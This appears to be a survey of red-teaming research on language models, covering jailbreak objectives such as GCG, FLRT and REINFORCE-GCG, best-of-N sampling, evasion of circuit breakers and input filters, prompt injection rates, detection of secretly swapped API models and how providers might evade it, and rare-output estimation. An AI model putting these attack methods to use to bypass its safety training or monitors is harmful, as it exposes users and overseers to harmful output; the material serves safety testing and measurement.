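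Evil twins show that reading an input isn't enough to predict what a model will do with it. A readable prompt already produces the target outputs, so its twin doesn't reveal a new behaviour. The main risk is that if a readable prompt gets harmful answers, its twin could hide the request from a person or filter that checks inputs. Melamed and colleagues suggest filtering out improbable text or paraphrasing inputs as defences. Their experiments used everyday instructions, so they don't measure this risk.

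### Can the outputs identify the prompt?

Different prompts that produce similar outputs also make it harder to recover a hidden prompt. Someone who wants a chatbot's confidential instructions can query it repeatedly and collect the answers, as in the attack that *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) describes, but several prompts may fit those answers about equally well. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work backwards from an answer to its prompt, one token at a time. Sampling from this model gives various prompts that all lead to similar responses.

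Exact output probabilities help narrow down which prompt produced them. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* used probabilities from several generation steps, which in one case raised the rate of exact prompt recovery from 17% to 60%. Prompts that lead to the same next token can also differ inside the model. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) compared prompts that led to the same translation and differed only in their delimiters, such as an arrow instead of a colon. In Llama 3.1 8B, the final-layer vectors at the delimiter were always at least 4.2 apart. Two different prompts therefore probably never have exactly the same output distribution, and an observer with precise enough probabilities could tell them apart.

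### Different images with identical outputs

Researchers had already found a similar effect in image classifiers. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built images that looked unrelated but received exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. They did this with a network $F$ that can run backwards. For each image, $F$ computes 1,000 class scores $z_s$ and a much longer list of leftover numbers $z_n$, which play no part in the classification. Taking the scores from one image and the leftovers $\tilde z_n$ from another gives a new image:

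$$x' = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde z_n)$$

The new image has the class probabilities of the first image but looks mostly like the second. The network was about as accurate as ordinary classifiers, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 28.7% for VGG19. A gradient search on the standard ResNet-152 produced approximate matches of the same kind, so the effect doesn't depend on the first network's unusual design.

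An image contains far more numbers than a list of 1,000 scores, so some images must share an output. The problem is that the scores leave out what a person would see in the picture, which Jacobsen and colleagues call excessive invariance. It is the opposite of the usual adversarial example, in which a change too small to notice alters the output.

They attribute this to the training objective, which a network can meet using any features that predict the label, while ignoring the rest. To test this, they added a pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, whose position revealed the class, and removed it at test time. The network made no errors on the training images but misclassified 57% of the test images. Adding a loss term that discouraged class information in the unused features reduced the test error to 35%.

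Jacobsen (2019) found in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that training a classifier to withstand small changes can make excessive invariance worse. Other work matches a network's internal activations instead of its outputs. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which people could barely recognise images whose activations in a network's deep layers matched those of a real photograph. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that images that match in several networks at once can look natural.

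The image results are stronger evidence of a fault than evil twins are. People can tell what the right output for a picture is, so a classifier that gives a dog and a ship the same probabilities is wrong about at least one of them. Evil twins are strings of garbled tokens, and nobody can say how a model should answer those. The closest equivalent in text would be two readable prompts with clearly different meanings and the same output distribution.

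### Imitating an altered copy of the model

In *FLRT*, Thompson and Sklar (2024) copied the chatbot they wanted to test and fine-tuned the copy on 2,500 harmful answers, so that it complied with harmful requests. They then searched for text to add to a request so that the original chatbot's next-token probabilities would match the copy's probabilities given the request alone.

Let $p_i$ be the copy's distribution for token $i$ of its own answer, and $q_i$ the tested model's distribution at the same point. The search tries to minimise the average divergence over the first $K$ tokens:

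$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\Vert\, q_i)$$

In practice, Thompson and Sklar use a cross-entropy that they describe as equivalent up to a constant, which is true if the average is weighted by the copy's probabilities. Their printed formula instead weights by the tested model's probabilities, so it is lowest when the tested model always picks the copy's most probable token. They also ignore improvements on tokens that already match fairly well, so they are searching for a rough match.

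The more common approach is a single-output search that forces the answer to begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". Thompson and Sklar found that well-defended models often produce the phrase and then refuse anyway, so the attack can fail even when its loss is almost zero. The phrase may also be very unnatural for the model. For one harmful request, Llama 3 8B gave "Sure" a probability of $8 \times 10^{-15}$ as the first token, compared with $4 \times 10^{-6}$ for "Here". The original model is more likely to produce an answer written by its own altered copy, and matching the copy's probabilities allows other wordings. The matching method still forces the first few tokens directly.

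The attack succeeded on 96% of 520 harmful requests for Llama 2 7B, 93% for Llama 3 8B, 95% for Phi-3 Mini and 99% for Vicuna 7B. GPT-4o judged success from greedily decoded answers. On Llama 2 7B, the highest success rate reported for earlier methods was 67%, and GCG's was 56%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the objective, because Thompson and Sklar also improved the optimiser and allowed longer inputs, and earlier papers judged success in different ways.

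They also optimised a single input on ten requests and three of the models together. It worked for 88% to 90% of new requests on those three models. On models not used in the search, the rate was 69% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 12% to 15% for versions of GPT-4 and 3% for Llama 3 8B.

Nobody knew in advance whether a prompt could make the original chatbot act like its altered copy. The successes show that prompts can still elicit the behaviour after refusal training. But the tester chooses the behaviour when training the copy, so the search is unlikely to find a kind of harm that nobody had thought of.

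### Detecting a changed model

Many people use models through an API, a service that takes inputs and returns outputs without giving access to the weights. The provider can compress, retrain or replace the model without telling them. Comparing output distributions can expose such changes.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether answers from an API and answers from a trusted copy of the model could come from the same distribution. It measures the distance between the two samples with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), using a kernel that counts the positions where two answers have the same token. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected compression and watermarking in a median of 77.4% of trials, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models (each endpoint is one provider's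 version of one model) as differing from the trusted copy.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, made such tests cheaper by choosing the inputs. They look for "border inputs", for which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied. If the first token's score leads the second's by $g$ and all other tokens are negligible, its probability at temperature $\tau$ is

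$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/\tau}}.$$

If two tokens have exactly tied scores, the model chooses each with 50% probability. Suppose an update to the model raises one token's score by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises only to 50.2%, but at temperature 0.001 it rises to 99.995%. If the token had already led by 2, the model would have chosen it practically every time at the low temperature, both before and after the update.

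The same calculation shows how much one sample reveals about a small change in $g$. The probability changes at a rate of $p(1-p)/\tau$, and a single draw has variance $p(1-p)$. Dividing the square of the rate by the variance gives

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\tau^2}.$$

If the two tokens tie, the ratio equals $1/(4\tau^2)$, which grows without limit as the temperature falls. If one token leads, $p(1-p)$ shrinks exponentially, so the ratio falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove the result for any number of tokens.

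Finding border inputs doesn't require gradients. The team sent each endpoint short random inputs, three times each at temperature 0, and kept those whose first output token varied. Exact ties between tokens should almost never happen, but rounding and hardware noise make some near-ties act like ties. The search found at least one border input for 78% of 131 endpoints.

To check for a change, the team samples the border inputs again and compares the first tokens with earlier ones. Even if the model hasn't changed, three new samples from a border input will all be the same token a quarter of the time, so the test averages over five inputs. On nine open models with small deliberate changes, the test scored a changed model higher than an unchanged one about 90% of the time. Checking every hour at this accuracy would cost about $2.20 a year, while the best earlier text-only method would cost $67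 a year for 88%.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A provider's public log confirmed one of them, the replacement of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a different 14-billion-parameter one. The test doesn't show whether a change is harmful, since either a safety update or the removal of a safeguard could trigger it.

A dishonest provider could also try to evade these tests. Repeated one-token queries are easy to spot, and the provider could send them to the genuine model, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic. The provider could instead use the substitute for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance when the provider substituted another model 20% of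 the time. Differences in the software that runs the model could cause false alarms.

The more recent *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reduces both problems by adjusting for differences in effective temperature and comparing each endpoint with a range of legitimate ways to run the same model. Its test kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 honest endpoints tested and detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests.

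## Does aiming at distributions find unsafe answers that single-output search misses?

Most optimisation attacks on chatbots try to force a fixed opening phrase such as "Sure, here is". On small open models, searching for inputs with high expected harm works clearly better than forcing a fixed phrase. Searching for inputs that give a uniform distribution over first tokens works about as well as forcing the phrase. Reading fifty answers to each input instead of one often makes more difference than switching to either of these targets.

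### Why a fixed reply is a poor target

Let $s$ be the fixed phrase. The probability that input $x$ leads to a harmful answer splits into two parts:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x) = P(s \mid x)\,P(\text{harm} \mid x, s) + P(\text{not } s \mid x)\,P(\text{harm} \mid x, \text{not } s)$$

A fixed-reply search raises only $P(s \mid x)$, the probability that input $x$ produces a chosen phrase $s$. Suppose one input produces the phrase 60% of the time, 2% of the answers that follow it are harmful, and no other answers are. Then 1.2% of that input's answers are harmful. A second input produces the phrase 1% of the time, and 30% of its other answers are harmful, so about 30% of all its answers are harmful. The search would still rank the first input higher.

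*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case similar to the first input. GCG found an input that made Gemma 1.1 7B give the phrase a probability above 60%, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly. Geisler and colleagues call the objective inconsistent because an attack can reach its target and still fail, as Thompson and Sklar also found.

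Getting the model to produce the fixed reply can also be very hard. In an example from *Dynamic Target Attack* (Xiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the fixed reply's log-probability rose from −52.6 to −39.1 after thousands of optimisation steps. A harmful answer sampled from the model itself had a log-probability of −36.7 before any optimisation toward it, making it about 8 million times as likely as the fixed reply at the start and still more likely than the fixed reply at the end. This is a single example, and log-probabilities of whole texts depend on their length.

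Geisler and colleagues add that developers are likely to train their models against this target first, since so many attacks use it. The measured success rate would then fall even if other harmful answers stayed just as easy to get.

### Searching for expected harm

Geisler and colleagues instead maximise the answer's expected harm score. If the judge's score equals the probability that an answer is harmful, this is a search for the highest possible rate of harmful answers, whatever their wording.

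The search uses the score-function gradient described earlier. To reduce noise, it weights each answer by its score minus the average score of the others. If three answers score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, their weights are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4, so the search makes the first answer more likely and the other two less likely. If all the scores were equal, the weights and the gradient would be zero, so the team also includes a constant score of 0.1 in the average.

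Each step uses up to four answers: the fixed reply, the greedy answer, one random sample, and the most likely harmful answer found so far. The team added this objective to GCG and to projected gradient descent (PGD), which optimises weighted mixtures of tokens and then converts them to real tokens. They tested both on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests for which HarmBench's judge classified the final greedy answer as harmful.

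| Model | GCG, fixed reply | GCG, expected harm | PGD, fixed reply | PGD, expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 | 88 | 56 | 82 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 | 87 | 54 | 84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56 | 17 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 73 | 57 | 69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 | 95 | 87 | 94 |

The new objective did better in all ten comparisons. The GCG version used the same judge during the search as in the final test, so some of its gain could come from exploiting that judge's mistakes. The PGD version used a different judge during the search and still gained, though less on the two Llama models.

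The team also attacked a version of Llama 3 8B protected by circuit breakers, a defence that trains the model to produce garbled text when it starts on harmful content. Searching for prompts that produce a fixed reply succeeded on 2% of requests, while searching for prompts that raise expected harm succeeded on 23%. The rate reached 50% when the search started from harmful answers that the unprotected model had given. The 50% figure covers only requests on which an attack on the unprotected model had already worked, so it isn't comparable with the other two.

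A fixed-reply search would not aim for some of the harmful answers. In some cases the model refused in its first sentences and then gave the harmful answer. In one run on Llama 3 8B, a random sample was harmful at step 7, and the greedy answer was harmful at step 17. After that, the fixed reply became less likely again while the answers stayed harmful.

But wide sampling contributed little to the gain. On Llama 3 8B, GCG with the fixed reply succeeded on 35% of requests, and adding a random sample to the objective left the rate about the same. Adding the best harmful answer so far raised it to 56%, and adding the greedy answer raised it to 73%. The results therefore show that a target adapted to the model's own answers beats a fixed one. But the final test checked only the greedy answer, so the results don't measure how many harmful answers such a test would miss.

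### Reading fifty answers instead of one

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*. They ran five existing attacks on the first 100 HarmBench requests, stored every intermediate input, and sampled many answers to each at temperature 0.7. The StrongREJECT judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and scores above 0.5 counted as harmful.

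The attacks included GCG and REINFORCE-GCG, Geisler and colleagues' version of it. AutoDAN paraphrases handwritten jailbreak templates, BEAST is a faster token search, and PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request after each failure. Two of the four target models had extra defences. Llama 3 8B had circuit breakers, and a "deeply aligned" Llama 2 7B was trained to return to refusing even after it had begun to comply. Each cell gives the percentage of requests that got at least one harmful answer, first with one sample per request and then with 50.

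| Attack | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 61 → 96 | 71 → 96 | 1 → 8 | 1 → 4 |
| BEAST | 9 → 27 | 21 → 52 | 1 → 3 | 0 → 4 |
| PAIR | 18 → 44 | 12 → 36 | 1 → 5 | 2 → 12 |
| GCG | 25 → 73 | 32 → 65 | 3 → 12 | 6 → 37 |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 37 → 84 | 37 → 68 | 4 → 13 | 12 → 54 |

More samples can only raise these rates, so a fair comparison holds computation constant. One GCG step takes as much computation as generating 92 answers of 256 tokens, and one REINFORCE-GCG step takes as much as generating 392. A full GCG run of 250 steps takes about as much as generating 23,000 answers, so 50 extra samples add only 0.2%. At equal computation, sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. The sampling versions matched the harm achieved by the original attacks with as little as a hundredth of the computation.

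The gain came from sampling many answers, not from randomness itself. Across all experiments, greedy answers were harmful 16.4% of the time and single random samples 14.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Drawing more samples also changed which model looked safer. GCG succeeded less often on Gemma 3 1B than on Llama 3.1 8B with one sample (25% against 32%), but more often with 50 (73% against 65%). This can happen when success is spread differently across requests. Suppose one attack always works on 30% of requests and never on the rest, while another works 10% of the time on every request. The first scores 30% however many samples the tester draws, while the second rises from 10% with one sample to 79% with fifteen. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a reversal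 on GPT-4.1 mini, where the weaker of two attacks on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

In Beyer and colleagues' tests, REINFORCE-GCG beat plain GCG on all four models, but by only 3 points on Llama 3.1 8B with 50 samples. On the circuit-breaker model, it succeeded on 4% of requests with one sample, compared with the 23% that Geisler and colleagues had reported for their greedy test. Beyer and colleagues used a different judge, fewer requests and half as many steps, any of which could explain the gap.

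Harmful answers were fairly easy to find even without searching for an attack. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, a single sampled answer to the unaltered request was harmful for 12% of requests, and 1,000 samples included at least one harmful answer for 71%. For the two defended models, the figures with 1,000 samples were 13% and 9%. Checking only one answer per request would have missed most of these cases.

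Beyer and colleagues also tracked how answers changed during an attack, and found that harm scores fell into two or three clusters. These roughly matched refusals, compliant but incomplete or irrelevant answers, and harmful answers. The probability of harm is the share of answers that don't refuse, multiplied by the share of those that are harmful. Optimisation with GCG made refusals less common but left the share of non-refusals that were harmful almost unchanged on every model except the deeply aligned Llama 2. Optimisation did even less for the other attacks. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently produced inputs that worked better than their first attempt.

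REINFORCE-GCG showed the same pattern even though it rewards harm directly, and even when Beyer and colleagues gave it StrongREJECT as its internal judge. So the fixed reply, which rewards compliance and doesn't measure harm, doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Beyer and colleagues have no explanation for it. These searches seem to find ways around the refusal, and which input they find has little effect on what the model says once it stops refusing.

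### A uniform first token

Beyer and colleagues also proposed an objective that mentions neither harm nor any particular reply. It maximises the entropy of the first token over a set $S$ of allowed tokens, which leaves out control tokens such as the one that ends an answer. Let $q$ be the first-token distribution, rescaled to sum to one over $S$, and let $u$ be the uniform distribution over $S$. Then

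$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, u) = \sum_{v \in S} q_v \ln \frac{q_v}{1/|S|} = \ln |S| - H(q).$$

Since $\ln |S|$ is constant, maximising the entropy is the same as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\text{output} \,\Vert\, \text{target})$ for a uniform target. Maximising entropy is therefore a distribution-level search with a fully specified target, and one of the few that researchers have tried for safety testing.

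Aiming for a uniform distribution should help because a model that refuses puts nearly all its first-token probability on a few openings, such as "I" or "Sorry". Spreading the probability out makes other openings more likely. In the three-response example, a uniform distribution would raise compliance on input A from 1% to 33%. It would also lower compliance for a model that already complied 90% of the time, so the target is useful only while refusals dominate. An exact match would be useless on a real vocabulary, because most answers would begin with an arbitrary word fragment, but the search only needs to move the distribution partway toward the target.

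Beyer and colleagues ran GCG with both objectives. Each cell gives the percentage success rate for the fixed reply, then for the entropy objective. They report these figures separately from those in the previous table, and the fixed-reply rates differ between the two sets.

| Model | 5 steps, 50 samples | 250 steps, 50 samples | 250 steps, 1 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 44 / 56 | 87 / 79 | 20 / 6 |
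| Llama 3.1 8B | 46 / 64 | 79 / 84 | 37 / 29 |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 7 / 3 | 11 / 7 | 2 / 1 |
| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 4 / 5 | 52 / 55 | 4 / 1 |

After all 250 steps, the entropy objective was ahead on two of the four models and behind on the other two with 50 samples. With one sample, it was behind on all four. The test used only 100 requests, so most of the 50-sample differences could be chance. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, the 5-point lead on Llama 3.1 8B is smaller than its standard error, and the 8-point deficit on Gemma is about one and a half standard errors.

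The advantage is clearest early in the search. After five steps on Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy objective led by 18 points (about two and a half standard errors). Fifty samples of the unaltered request had already reached 46%, so five steps toward the fixed reply had gained nothing. Five GCG steps and 50 samples take about as much compute as generating 500 answers. With that compute, the entropy objective reached 64%, roughly the same as 1,000 samples of the unaltered request (61% to 71%, depending on temperature).

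Raising the temperature is a simpler way to spread out the probabilities, but it affects every token. On Llama 3.1 8B, success peaked near a temperature of 1 and dropped sharply above it as the answers became incoherent. The entropy objective changes only the first token directly. When Beyer and colleagues applied it to more tokens, it worked no better and sometimes produced incoherent text.

The harmful answers found by the entropy search opened with words closer to those the model uses for harmless requests, while inputs optimised for a fixed reply tended to make the model recite that reply. In one case, HarmBench had paired a request about a romance scam with a reply announcing a technical support scam. The fixed-reply search produced the technical support scam, and the entropy search produced the romance scam.

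Beyer and colleagues suggest that the deeply aligned model was vulnerable because its training covered only one class of compliant openings. But the fixed reply did almost as well on this model (52% against 55%), so this is not a good example of a failure that single-output search misses. *Steering Away from Refusal* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2026) also reports high success rates for an attack based on first-token distributions, including on the closed model GPT-4.1.

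### Leaks that greedy tests miss

Looking at the whole distribution instead of one answer also matters for unlearning, or training a model to forget particular information. Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Greedy answers to questions about the books suggested that the information was gone, but sampled answers still contained it. For 38% of the questions, the upper confidence bound on the probability of a leak was above 10%. The leak rate itself is somewhat lower than this bound. With 1,024 answers per question, the number they drew in other tests, a 95% bound above 10% would require more than 80 leaks.

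They also compared unlearning methods on questions about invented authors. Some pairs of models leaked equally under greedy decoding but had very different distributions of leakage when sampled. They tested Phi-1.5, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, and again the models looked safer under greedy decoding than when sampled.

Their proposed defence reverses the entropy attack by training the model to have low entropy on questions about the forgotten material, so that sampling almost always returns the same safe answer. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, object that this makes answers less varied without ensuring that the model never samples the sensitive tokens.

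Reisizadeh and colleagues also object to averaging leakage over samples, because one leak can be catastrophic. They measure the expected score of the worst of $k$ answers:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(S_1, \dots, S_k)\right]$$

Here $S_j$ is the leakage score of answer $j$. In nearly all their tests, this value rose sharply with $k$, but the unlearning methods ranked in almost the same order as under greedy decoding. So sampling can reveal much more leakage without changing which method looks best, although it did change the ranking in Beyer and colleagues' comparison of Gemma and Llama.

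The worst of many answers can also be a lucky guess. In one of the paper's examples, models must give the new number of a bus route that used to be 666, and the correct answer is 669. All three unlearned models gave 669 in the worst of 64 answers. So did the comparison model labelled "Retrain", which in this benchmark normally means a model trained without the text being unlearned.

### When only the worst answer matters

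Someone who wants working instructions for a weapon needs to get them only once. By the formula given earlier, the chance of getting a harmful answer in $n$ samples from a single input depends only on the probability $p$ that one sample is harmful. An input with probabilities (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) for refusing, hedging and complying is therefore as useful to this attacker as one with (0.10, 0.80, 0.10). If one harmful answer does all the damage, a tester should maximise $p$, or the severity of the worst answer, and has no reason to specify a full target distribution. Beyer and colleagues themselves measure success by the most harmful answer in the sample.

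Other attackers need reliability, for example to share an input with others. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds. With ten attempts, an input that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, but only a 0.0006% chance of succeeding every time. At a 90% success rate, the two figures are almost 100% and 35%. Both measures depend only on the success rate $p$.

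A fuller description of the distribution is needed when some kinds of answer do more harm than others. If a hedged answer has a harm score of 1 and a compliant one has a score of 10, the two inputs above have expected harm scores of 1.3 and 1.8. A fuller description is also needed for harms such as bias.

The worst-case argument is about what to measure and doesn't settle how to search. Early results on Llama 3.1 8B suggest that an attacker who cares only about the worst answer may still find it faster by aiming for a spread-out distribution over the first token. Whether this is worth doing depends on how it compares with simpler searches that use the same amount of computation, and so far the results are close.

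### How many flagged answers are really harmful?

Drawing more answers gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, and one false alarm is enough for a run to count as a success. Beyer and colleagues had two people check 400 answers that StrongREJECT had flagged. Of the flagged greedy answers, 59% were really harmful, compared with 54% of the flagged answers from runs where the judge had flagged only one sample.

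They conclude that sampling still helps after correcting for the judge's errors. For GCG on Llama 3.1 8B, they lower the single-sample rate from 32% to 25% and the 50-sample rate from 65% to 62%. The first correction looks too small, since 59% of 32% is 19%. The second is small because most successful runs contain several flagged answers, and at least one of them is probably harmful. That reasoning holds only if the judge's errors on different answers to the same request are mostly unrelated.

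*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), from the same Munich group, gives reason to doubt this. It compares judges with 6,642 human labels and finds that the judges' accuracy varies widely between requests. On several requests, nearly all the judges agreed and were consistently wrong, which more samples can't correct.

StrongREJECT had flagged all the labelled answers. The paper counts 1,437 of them as harmful, which is 22%, but prints the figure as 78%. The 22% is probably right, because the paper also reports fewer answers at higher harm ratings. In one comparison, an attack that makes thousands of small random changes to a request had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after it. The paper describes judges as little better than a coin flip, but this applies to a difficult set of answers, which excludes the obvious refusals that StrongREJECT had already filtered out.

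Human ratings in the same study support Beyer and colleagues' finding about harm, because the answers did not become consistently more harmful as the attacks progressed. The labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not work, so the share of answers that were dangerous in practice would be lower than the share labelled harmful.

The measured success rate of repeating a request can also depend on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), sending unchanged requests many times succeeded on 100% of them when the check only looked for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% with a stricter judge model and 42% in an informal manual review. Repeated sampling does seem to uncover real failures, but far fewer than the refusal-phrase check suggests.

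Greedy answers are also more informative for some requests than for others. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) looked at requests that models answered harmlessly, without refusing, under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 2, only 0.72% to 1.40% of sampled answers to these requests were harmful, depending on the model. If a 1% risk were spread evenly over the requests, 50 samples per request would still produce at least one harmful answer for about 39% of them. If a few requests accounted for most of the harmful answers, that figure would be much lower.

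### Tests on current models

The models in Geisler and colleagues' and Beyer and colleagues' comparisons have at most 8 billion parameters and are much weaker than current systems. Stronger models resist known attacks better. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests with four families of automated attack, and all three models resisted most attacks. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Using a panel reduces errors by individual judges but not the shared errors that *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes.

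Repeated attempts have also made attacks on commercial models more likely to succeed, at least until recently. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks of this kind on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

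The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.8% for Fable 5. These tests may use different attacks for different attempts, so they don't isolate the effect of sampling one input repeatedly. They do suggest that repetition alone now achieves much less than it did on the small models.

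None of these figures shows whether a search that targets expected harm or a uniform first token would find more unsafe answers. Only the developers of closed models could run GCG and its variants directly on them, but anyone with enough computing power could repeat Beyer and colleagues' comparison on larger open models.

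## How are inputs found that make rare behaviour more frequent?

A chatbot can also produce harmful answers to messages that don't ask for them, for example by encouraging self-harm in a conversation about family finances. To test for this, developers can search for a message that an ordinary user might write and that makes the harmful behaviour more frequent, raising it from, say, one answer in a million to one in ten.

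Even a one-in-a-million rate of harmful answers matters for a widely used model. At a million queries a day, it leads to one harmful answer a day on average (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*).

### Why plain sampling gives the search no signal

Suppose a search draws 100 answers to each candidate prompt and keeps the prompt with the highest behaviour rate. If the true rate is one in a million, the 100 answers include the behaviour 0.01% of the time. A candidate that raises the rate a hundredfold still scores zero 99% of the time, so the search can't distinguish a large improvement from no change, and the score-function gradient has the same problem.

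Drawing more answers improves the estimate of a rare behaviour's rate only slowly. If the behaviour occurs at a small rate $p$, the standard error from $n$ answers is about $1/\sqrt{np}$ of the rate. Measuring a one-in-a-million rate to within 10% therefore takes about 100 million answers per prompt.

For many harmful requests, real models have a low but nonzero chance of giving a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B's greedy answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of the requests had at least one harmful answer among the 10,000 samples. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

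### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws answers from a different distribution, the proposal, in which the behaviour is common, and then corrects for the difference. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the tested model's probability for answer $y$, $Q(y \mid x)$ the proposal's, and $h(y)$ 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Then

$$P(c \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\left[\frac{P(y \mid x)}{Q(y \mid x)}\,h(y)\right],$$

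provided that $Q$ can produce every answer that counts. Suppose the true rate is one in a million and the proposal shows the behaviour half the time, with the relevant answers in the right proportions. Each of those answers then has a weight of $2 \times 10^{-6}$, and 1,000 draws give the rate to within about 3%. Plain sampling would need a billion draws for the same precision. Real proposals do worse, because they get the proportions wrong. If a proposal rarely writes the kind of harmful answer that the model favours, most estimates will be too low.

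Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied the idea to a slightly different probability. They estimated how often a chosen token would be the model's greedy answer to inputs drawn from a fixed distribution, so only the input was random. The tokens had probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, which they had measured on about 4 billion random inputs, but each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

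One of their proposals came from turning GCG into a random walk that spends more time on inputs favouring the chosen token. They note that almost any red-teaming method can become an estimator in this way, as long as the weights are computable. But such an estimator returns zero if it finds no inputs that trigger the behaviour.

Wu and Hilton therefore also tried estimating the token's probability from the model's internal activations. Their method splits each activation vector just before the output layer into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them in every possible pairing. This turns $n$ real activations into $n^2$ artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the token. It doesn't need any input that triggers the token. To show why this could matter, Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody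 could find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

On transformers with one, two and four layers, importance sampling was more accurate than the activation method, and both were more accurate than plain sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found weaknesses in both methods on the same data. The importance-sampling estimates were often zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had corrected for zeros with a fitted formula that requires the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have. The activation method overestimated, most of all for the rarest tokens, because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

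Parulekar and Liu's alternative breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Let $s$ be the target token's lead over its strongest rival, which is negative while another token is winning. For rising thresholds $L_1 < \dots < L_K = 0$,

$$P(s \ge 0) = P(s \ge L_1) \prod_{k=2}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}).$$

The algorithm can estimate a one-in-a-million probability in six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At every step, it discards the activations below the threshold, copies the rest and randomly shifts the copies. Its estimates were less biased than those of the earlier activation method but varied more. Which method scored better depended on the penalty for underestimating a risk, since a method that tends to overestimate does well when underestimates are penalised most heavily. Both activation methods estimate a probability without producing a prompt, so they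 can't by themselves show what a user would have to type.

Angell and colleagues estimate the behaviour rate for one fixed prompt, which is what a prompt search needs. Their proposal distribution is an unsafe version of the tested model. To make it, they average the model's activations over harmful examples and over harmless ones, then add the difference to the activations while the model writes. They can keep the proposal close to the original model by blending the two models' probabilities or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. They report matching the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and estimating rates around $10^{-4}$ from 500 answers. They compare their estimates with 10,000 plain samples, which would contain one harmful answer on average at that rate, so much lower estimates have no direct check. The method also needs the model's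 weights.

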